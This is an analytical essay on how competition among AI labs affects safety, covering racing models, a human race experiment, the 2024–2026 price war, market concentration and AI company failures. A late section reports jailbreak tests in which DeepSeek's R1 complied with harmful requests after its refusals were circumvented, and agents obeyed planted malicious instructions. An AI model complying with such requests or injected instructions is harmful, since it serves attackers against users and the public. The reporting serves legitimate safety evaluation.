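Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the labs value income for each month they wait. κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the total is 8.25 percent a month. Under a common rule, it is just r, or 0.25 percent.

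The first term, 0.75 percent, is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds but gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. The other 7.5 percent comes from the contest. At this value of κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if it had no lead.

Removing the contest from the model lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction that a common rule achieves. The contest's share depends on the order of the calculation, and it drops to 39 percent if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. The contest and the labs' disregard for some of the danger multiply each other's effects, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. The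 average of the two shares is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

These numbers are much less solid than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't show that competition makes them do so. When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

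The common rule also serves the labs' interests, which differ from the public's. The calculation leaves out both the benefits customers would lose during four extra years of waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders. Counting the lost benefits would favor a shorter wait, while counting the harm would favor a longer one, so 69 months could be too long or too short for everyone else.

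In Gan's model, two racing labs take about 28 months with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five take under 15 months with an 81 percent chance. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. For these figures, he assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if the pace stays the same. If each lab instead brings its own fixed danger, individual labs may slow down once there are more than three, but total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, in every case he calculates.

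In this model, one lab achieves little by being careful alone. If it slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three labs would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm, since they expect rivals to slow down in response. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up when the prize is small.

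Requiring labs to put more computing power into safety helps, but they respond by racing harder. When every lab must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but it would be 4 percent if a common rule also set the labs' pace. Gan therefore doubts that a voluntary safety accord of September 2026, which set no limit on speed, would slow anyone down.

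His most surprising result is that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone forcing them to, if they all published their discoveries at once. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would have to count all the danger its research added.

Publishing the weights of a finished model doesn't meet these conditions. The developer has already had a lead while training it, and may keep the training methods secret. Gan notes that delayed publication, private research and foreign rivals would all bring back reasons to race. He also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so his calculation leaves out people who download a model to do harm.

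### Competition among companies that build on AI models

In the racing models, safety work slows a developer down. For a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model, safety may be more like ordinary product quality. Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes offer bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each mistake hurts the agency's reputation or leads to penalties. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. Competition therefore leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit.

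Adding more companies can make each one's product less safe. Suppose the products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), doubling the data used for safety training halves the number of accidents, and the AI model's provider does little safety work. By Tsoy's formulas, two companies would each use 29 percent more safety data than the amount that would maximize the industry's profit. With five companies, each would use 20 percent less than each of the two did, though still 91 percent more than the profit-maximizing amount for an industry of five. Each of the five sells less, so a given safety improvement saves it less money, which is the same problem small software sellers had with patches.

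The provider, by contrast, invests more in safety when it has more customers, because its safety work improves every product built on its model. But it negotiates a separate fee with each customer and receives only part of what they gain. The customers might all be better off if they paid for a safer model together, but no single negotiation achieves this. Tsoy finds that a subsidy to the provider could help. Fines for accidents also raise safety investment, though they cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

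The model has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when frontier labs compete. It also excludes catastrophes and covers only errors that more training data would reduce. Tsoy's main comparison of investment with the level that is best for the market omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, so investment above that level may still be less than consumers would want.

### How well the assumptions fit real companies

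None of these results comes from data on how AI companies choose between speed and safety. Choi and colleagues support their assumptions with reports by competition authorities and other research. Tsoy uses a relationship between training data and errors that researchers have measured in AI systems, but the companies' responses to it are theoretical. Older industries and the AI industry itself still offer some rough checks on these results.

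The evidence on the first-mover advantage is the most mixed. Netscape and Google both lost early leads, while Windows kept its position for decades despite its poor security. Choi and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that a lead based on user data weakens when extra data stops improving the product. To estimate Gan's κ, a researcher would need to know how many customers a lab gains by releasing a month earlier and how many of them remain a year later.

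Developers clearly face a trade-off between safety and speed before a release, as Microsoft's two-month halt to Windows development showed. After a release, moving faster can improve safety, as it did when rivalry sped up patches. The racing models mostly describe the period before a release, which matters more if a bad release can't be undone.

The research on similarities between separately developed models gives some support to the idea that their risks are correlated. But it doesn't measure how likely one lab's model is to be unsafe if a rival's is, and the release decision depends on that probability.

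### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had ordinary people play a simplified version of the AI race online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played as a technology company competing with one other player.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 units for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

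Choosing Unsafe put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

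The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with a maximum of 60 percent, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Players' general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. The regressions and the discussion clearly support this direction, although the caption of one chart reverses it.

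The rules help explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game with the 90 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe every time and won would lose everything nine times in ten. But a single Unsafe choice carried only a 10 percent risk, and it was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. A player who did this could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe.

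The title's claim about falling behind comes from a later analysis that the researchers hadn't planned. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. For example, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57 percent of the time if they were one step further behind.

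This evidence is weak. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. It also holds mainly for players who had just chosen Safe. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more Unsafe choices in the same regression. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no significant effect of being behind.

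Copying the rival was a stronger pattern. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 70 percent. But some of this may reflect differences between pairs. When the researchers allowed each pair its own starting tendency, the odds for a player who had just chosen Safe were only about a third higher after the rival chose Unsafe, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Each choice also depended on the whole history of the game, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these figures as the effect of one move on the next.

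The players weren't running companies, and 44 percent of them came from South Africa, so the sample is weak evidence of how executives in San Francisco would behave. The experiment also left out harm to third parties, which is central to the safety debate. An Unsafe choice could keep the player's rival from winning the prize, but it could not cause a disaster for anyone else. Most importantly, every participant had a rival. To find out whether competition itself makes people less careful, the researchers would need a group that played alone with the same risks and rewards, and a group with more than two competitors.

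## The AI price war of 2024 to 2026

In the racing models, labs compete to release first. Since 2024, real labs have also competed on price, and a lab that earns less from each customer may have less to spend on safety.

Software companies that build on an AI model usually pay by the token, a unit of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. They pay more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which they send. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, a little less than the King James Bible.

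### From GPT-4 to the releases of September 2026

In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, then the strongest model on sale. The price war began in China in May 2024, when DeepSeek, a small lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V2 model at 1 yuan (14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within ten days ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, was offering input at 0.8 yuan. On May 21 Alibaba cut the input price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two smaller models free.

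Most people outside China noticed the price war only when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, in January 2025. On many mathematics and coding tests, R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which cost 27 times as much. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model. A week later, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80 percent.

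Chinese companies made a second round of price cuts in May and June 2026. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99 percent, Tencent cut the price of one of its own by nearly 70 percent, and MiniMax and Alibaba offered their newest models at half price. On July 30, OpenAI lowered the prices of two of its three GPT-5.6 models, which had been on sale for only three weeks (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

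| Date | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30 | 60 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 15 | 60 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3, after the cut | 2 | 8 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (strongest) | 5, unchanged | 30, unchanged |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra (middle) | 2.50, cut to 2 | 15, cut to 12 |
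| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 1, cut to 0.20 | 6, cut to 1.20 |

The price of any given level of ability has collapsed, but the price of the best model on offer has fallen much less. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna matches the best models of a year before at about 6 percent of their cost per task. Sol's output tokens, by contrast, cost half as much as GPT-4's had three years earlier, and nearly four times as much as o3's.

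On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other, although both had called for a slowdown in frontier development earlier that month. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 percent less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5 while matching the company's flagship, Fable 5.1. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6, undercutting Anthropic per token. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the cost of running a model depends on how many tokens it needs for a task as well as on the price per token.

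Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before and advertised it as good value. Mills (2026) observed in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that much of its price advantage was gone within 24 hours.

### Efficiency, margins and subsidy

A seller may cut its price because it has found a cheaper way to run the model, because it accepts a smaller profit, or because investors or another part of the business are covering a loss. Customers pay the same in each case, but the effect on the seller's safety budget differs because only the first leaves its profit intact.

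DeepSeek's low prices came largely from efficiency. The model underlying R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it does far less arithmetic than its size suggests. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service, which showed that R1's list price was well above the cost of running the model. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, and the tokens would have brought in $562,027 at list price. DeepSeek's real income was much lower because it gave many tokens away in its free app and sold others at a discount, and the cost figure excludes research and training.

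The larger Chinese companies' price cuts of May 2024 look more like subsidies. Alibaba's costs are unlikely to have fallen by 97 percent overnight. Alibaba and Baidu also sell cloud computing, so they could lose money on a model to win a cloud customer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in an interview that summer that his company charged slightly more than its costs, while bigger rivals with costlier models were losing money to match its prices.

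OpenAI attributes its July 2026 price cuts to efficiency gains. Under engineers' direction, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote low-level code, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Its experiments also made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If these gains were separate and applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30 percent, but its price fell by 80 percent. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, but it already had most of those when it set Luna's original price three weeks earlier. Some of the cut therefore probably came from Luna's profit margin, which may have been very wide at launch.

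The evidence of lower margins is clearer for big customers. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) describes deep discounts that OpenAI gave to the software companies Replit and DataCamp and to an American bank. If other buyers pay full price for the same model, a drop in the cost of running it can't explain these discounts. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI was losing more money, which is also consistent with subsidized prices. But the losses don't prove that it sells tokens below cost, because a lab can profit on every token and spend more than that profit on research.

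Anthropic's accounts are more informative because it had to disclose them to sell shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Over the same three months, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent.

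If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, and Anthropic's costs had been the same, the missing $600 million would have brought the margin back up to about 18 percent. This estimate overstates the damage, because many of the price cuts came with new models that may also cost less to run. Anthropic mainly blames short-term rentals of computing power. Its $567 million third-quarter operating loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so its customers were paying more than it cost to serve them, even during the price war.

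Lower prices can also raise a lab's revenue if customers use enough additional AI. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes a cycle in which cheaper AI widens use, and the revenue pays for research that makes AI cheaper again. After an 80 percent price cut, though, customers must use five times as much to restore the lost revenue. Mills cites a report by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that total AI spending was rising as prices fell. But SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest corporate users peaked in July 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. These figures are inconclusive, because a company whose bill stays flat while prices fall is using more AI than before.

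### Why customers can leave

Most labs sell their models in much the same way. A customer's program sends text over the internet and gets text back, so the customer can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Services such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through a single connection.

Some customers do switch providers. In May 2026 Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work for hundreds of engineers at Rippling, which makes HR software, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By October OpenAI was ahead, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Ramp, which issues corporate cards to tens of thousands of American businesses, sees similar switching on a larger scale. According to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Ramp's data, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, by 41 percent to 39,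 and led by almost 44 to almost 40 in July, but OpenAI was growing faster again in the third quarter. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology, and many of the largest corporations aren't among them.

Open-weight models limit what a lab can charge, even to customers who never switch. Anyone with suitable chips can download such a model, run it and sell access to it. These sellers compete with each other and don't have to recover the cost of training, so the price settles near the cost of running the model. A lab with a better closed model can add to that price only what the improvement is worth to the buyer.

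In August 2026, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10 (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). Sonnet is worth the extra money only for work where its answers are worth at least $5.60 more per million tokens. One entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70 percent of his work. If both models used the same number of tokens for the same work, he would pay 39 percent less by sending that share to GLM and the rest to Sonnet than by using Sonnet alone. Anthropic dropped its plan to raise Sonnet 5's price.

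The limit is loose, however. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter that month were Chinese, but American models earned more revenue. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. By those figures, closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones.

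Brookings attributes this to the cost of switching. Applications come to depend on one model's behaviour, and hundreds of them had to make expensive changes when OpenAI altered access to an older model. Contracts also discourage customers from switching. In *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (2026), Parekh describes large companies that promise to spend millions of dollars a year with one lab in return for a discount. But part of the revenue gap must reflect quality, since buyers who need the best answers have no open-weight equivalent to move to.

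Rippling's reversal took less than six months, which suggests that the first-mover advantage is small for coding tools. A small advantage makes skipping tests less tempting, as in the two-lab example, so easy switching could improve safety before release, though it reduces profits afterwards. Consumers probably switch less readily than businesses do.

### How many companies are really competing?

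By a strict count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier labs. xAI is somewhat behind them, and at least half a dozen Chinese companies sell models that are good enough for much everyday work. That is a lot of rivals for a product that costs billions to develop.

Far fewer companies sit below them in the supply chain. Brookings estimates that three firms control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, identifies them as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at between 80 and 95 percent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. The article's figures are a few years old, and Google and Amazon now design their own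 AI chips, but both were already among the three dominant cloud firms.

The same article argues that open models are unlikely to fix this, because they run on the same chips and in the same data centres as closed ones. A cloud company can favour its own AI model over a customer's, or bundle its model with its cloud service. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected such control over infrastructure to concentrate the market in AI models too. They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant, with Meta in mind, that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. But a small Chinese lab did the most to push down the leaders' prices. *Old Moats for New Models* also lists safety procedures among the assets that protect incumbents, since a newcomer may struggle to match a large lab's testing. If that is right, more expensive safety work would reduce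 the number of competitors.

Some AI labs have close financial ties to their rivals. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and The State of AI, an industry website, reports that Google holds about 14 percent. Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers, with commitments of $121.3 billion for cloud services. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it for users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic also reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025.

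These partners can't simply vote on how Anthropic operates. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares, and a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the voting power in most matters. But even without votes, a supplier can put pressure on a customer that has nowhere else to buy.

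Many companies therefore compete to sell AI models, but only a few supply the computing those models run on. Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI is not a natural monopoly still holds, because it covers only the models. The hope that having many labs will keep power dispersed looks weaker, because ten labs that rent computing from the same three providers are less independent than they seem. The computing providers also have less reason to dislike the price war. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley expects cheap Chinese models to raise total demand for computing.

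### From thin margins to weaker safety

A team that looks for dangerous abilities in a model brings in no immediate revenue, and customers won't notice if it is cut in half, so it is an obvious place to save when money is short. Thin margins can do harm even when money is plentiful, because a lab with less profit to lose is more likely to skip its safety tests, as in the two-lab example. If a scandal drives away a tenth of the customers of a lab with $70 billion in annual revenue, the lab loses $1.4 billion a year in profit at a 20 percent margin, but only $140 million at a 2 percent margin.

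Nobody has measured this effect in AI, but the MIT economist Nancy Rose measured something like it in airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the profits of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later accidents. Airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents after less profitable periods, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller carriers. Her analysis allowed for differences in how much and what kind of flying the airlines did, but it couldn't rule out that something else, such as poor management, caused both the low profits and the accidents.

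The best counterargument also comes from the airline industry. In 1978, Congress deregulated fares and routes, and a long period of price wars and bankruptcies followed, but flying kept getting safer. Rose concluded in a later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), that deregulation had not made it more dangerous. Her two findings are compatible, because low profits may have made individual airlines a little less careful while better aircraft and training improved the whole industry. The Federal Aviation Administration also continued to set minimum standards and inspect airlines, whereas frontier labs have no inspector with comparable powers. Airline crashes are also public and kill the airline's own customers, while much of the possible harm from AI would fall on people who are not the labs' customers.

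Rose's findings on smaller airlines suggest that labs short of cash are the first place to look for trouble. Anthropic is not short of cash. Nolan puts the cash, investments and credit available to it at $146.6 billion at the end of September 2026, so it could pay for almost any amount of testing. But it has also committed to spending $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages $45 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. WorldCom was in a comparable position when it signed long leases for network capacity and prices then fell. The commitments are harmless if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing, but if revenue stalls, they will be much harder to cut than a safety team.

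### What labs spend on safety

The direct test would be whether labs spent less on safety as prices fell. The available figures are too limited for this test because they are isolated, they mostly come from one company, and none shows a trend.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of future AI systems a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Former members told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team, said in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. Both reports are worrying, but most of the events they describe happened before the price war reached OpenAI, and former staff blamed the company's priorities more than its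 finances.

Even a complete set of accounts would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could book the cost as either safety or product development. The conclusion would also depend on whether one measured the amount spent on safety or its share of total spending. If a lab's total spending grew tenfold and safety's share fell from 10 to 5 percent, the lab would be spending five times as much on safety, but that spending would still be falling behind the growth of its models.

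Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company uses its prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds like a normal business. This is one commentator's reading of a sales document, but it is evidence about what Anthropic thinks investors want to hear.

The release of Opus 5.5 suggests the opposite. Anthropic said that the model had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. It also gave this cheaper model the safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and AI development that it had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. This description is the company's own.

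Customers may be a greater obstacle than costs. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian attributed the disappointing sales of an earlier model, Fable 5, to its price and to Anthropic's requirement that users' data be kept for 30 days. Stored data can help a lab investigate misuse. If Anthropic kept the data for that reason, a safeguard was partly responsible for driving buyers away, contrary to Frazier's hope that corporate customers would reward safer models.

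### How cheap models can help

Falling prices reduce the cost of safety work that AI can do. OpenAI's coding agents can act without asking a person each time, and in one mode a second model reviews risky actions first and blocks many of them. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Luna would take over this job from GPT-5.4 and reviews would cost about a tenth as much. The same budget could then cover about ten times as many reviews. Lower prices also make it cheaper to try thousands of trick questions on a new model before release or to search old software for flaws. Attackers pay less too, so the benefit depends on whether defenders use the cheaper models first.

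Competition on price might also draw engineers away from the most dangerous work, because engineers who are making existing models run faster aren't building more powerful ones. Mills describes labs that for years tried to have the strongest model and now try to have the cheapest. Forlini and Nolan point out that the releases of September 22 were not a major step up in capability, and suggest that everyday business customers may matter more to the labs' future than the frontier does.

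But efficiency and capability are hard to separate, and the price war has changed what labs sell more than what they are trying to build. Opus 5.5 was as good as a flagship model and cost less than its predecessor. A lab that halves the computing power needed for each answer can use the rest for research, and OpenAI has said it plans to put its revenue into the next generation of models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, and as a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

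### Safeguards on the cheapest models

Some labs whose models hold prices down have weaker safeguards than their competitors. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 on 50 harmful requests from a standard set, using an automated method to get around its refusals. R1 complied with all 50. The same method worked 96 percent of the time on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, 86 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26 percent on its o1-preview.

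The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result that September. When its testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, a newer version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The centre's job includes promoting American AI, so it had a reason to look for such differences, but its findings agree with Cisco's. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so the percentages may no longer hold.

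GPT-4o's poor score shows that a closed, expensive model can also have weak refusals, and open models can be tested carefully. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Those copies were still less capable in those areas than o3, OpenAI's closed model.

The lasting difference between open-weight models and those a company runs itself is how much control the developer keeps after release. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that users can more easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it unmonitored. A company that runs its own model can at least close a user's account. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that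 would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. It isn't clear how many of those customers were dangerous, but enforcing the rules costs money, and that cost takes a larger share of profit when margins are 15 percent than when they are 50 percent.

A price war can therefore make AI use less safe without any lab cutting its safety budget, because customers move to less safe models. If a quarter of all malicious requests go to a model that complies with 94 percent of them, and the rest go to models that comply with 8 percent, about 30 percent succeed overall. If half go to the more compliant model, 51 percent succeed. People with harmful plans will also look for the model most likely to help them, so its market share hardly matters to a determined attacker.

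## AI companies that failed or were absorbed

In a price war, some companies close and others sell themselves to bigger ones. When telecoms carriers went bankrupt, most of their cables kept working under new owners. When an AI company closes or is sold, its trained model, its stored private conversations and the team that understands both can all end up in different places.

### Products that stopped working

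Builder.ai, a London company, promised that its AI would make ordering an app as easy as ordering a pizza. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In early 2025 it cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million. A lender then seized most of its cash, and in May the company said it would enter insolvency. Most of its staff lost their jobs, and customers whose apps ran on its servers had to move them or risk losing them. Human engineers had done much of the work, so the company had little AI for anyone to buy.

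Humane sold a $699 talking badge called the AI Pin. In February 2025 it announced that HP would pay $116 million to acquire its software and patents and hire most of its staff. Ten days later Humane switched off the servers, which disabled nearly all of the badges' functions, and deleted customers' data. Only recent buyers got refunds. Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children, ran out of money in December 2024, but it later released software that let owners run the robot from a computer at home.

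These products stopped working because they depended on their makers' servers. An open-weight model remains usable after its developer goes bankrupt because users already have copies, but nobody then has a duty to fix its flaws.

### Hiring the team and licensing the model

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, lost nearly all of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, including two of its founders. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors and never went bankrupt. It kept Pi running, though it later limited free use, and turned to selling AI to businesses.

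In what lawyers call a reverse acquihire, the buyer offers jobs to the people it wants and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. Most of the fee goes to the start-up's investors, who might otherwise object to losing the team. The start-up formally remains independent, and if the licence is non-exclusive, it can sell the same technology to others.

American law requires companies to report large acquisitions and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the government decides whether to investigate. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, this duty applies when a company acquires "assets or stock". Employees are neither assets nor stock, and a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as an asset purchase because the seller can still use what it has licensed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an unreported deal, but by then the team has moved and there may be no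 working company to restore.

The FTC's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency would examine these deals. The next month, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal pressed for enforcement in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in March the agency's top antitrust official said such deals seemed to have no purpose except to avoid reporting.

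Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did review the Inflection deal. According to Computer Weekly, it reasoned that a team with the right know-how is the core of an AI business, so hiring one may count as a merger even if no other assets are transferred. But the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition, because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Closing the reporting loophole might therefore change less than the senators hope. A start-up with few customers will look harmless in most merger reviews, even if it might have become a serious rival.

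### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

The best-known AI failure of 2026 also began with a licensing-and-hiring deal. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 because he thought it was too slow to release chatbots. He co-founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire Shazeer and several colleagues. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

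Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as the news site 404 Media reported them. The company's monthly spending on computing, its largest cost, fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026, partly because it adapted cheap open-weight models instead of developing its own. But revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and by August the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

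Families had sued Character.ai over harm to their children, and 46 states and territories were investigating it. Its chief executive told the court that potential investors were worried about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Liability can therefore discipline a company through its investors, even if the company could never pay. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

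Google's deal with Character.AI probably made the company's problems worse. Siegler (2026) argues in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that the deal gutted the company, but acknowledges that the safety problems had started earlier. Shortly before the bankruptcy, Disney hired the chief executive who took over after the deal, along with much of his technical team. Other employees had already quit because they doubted that the company would last. Whoever takes over the chatbots will have to manage their safety without many of the people who built them.

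Disney was also the opening bidder for some of the assets. It agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. That is less than 1 percent of what Google paid two years earlier, which suggests Google was paying mostly for people.

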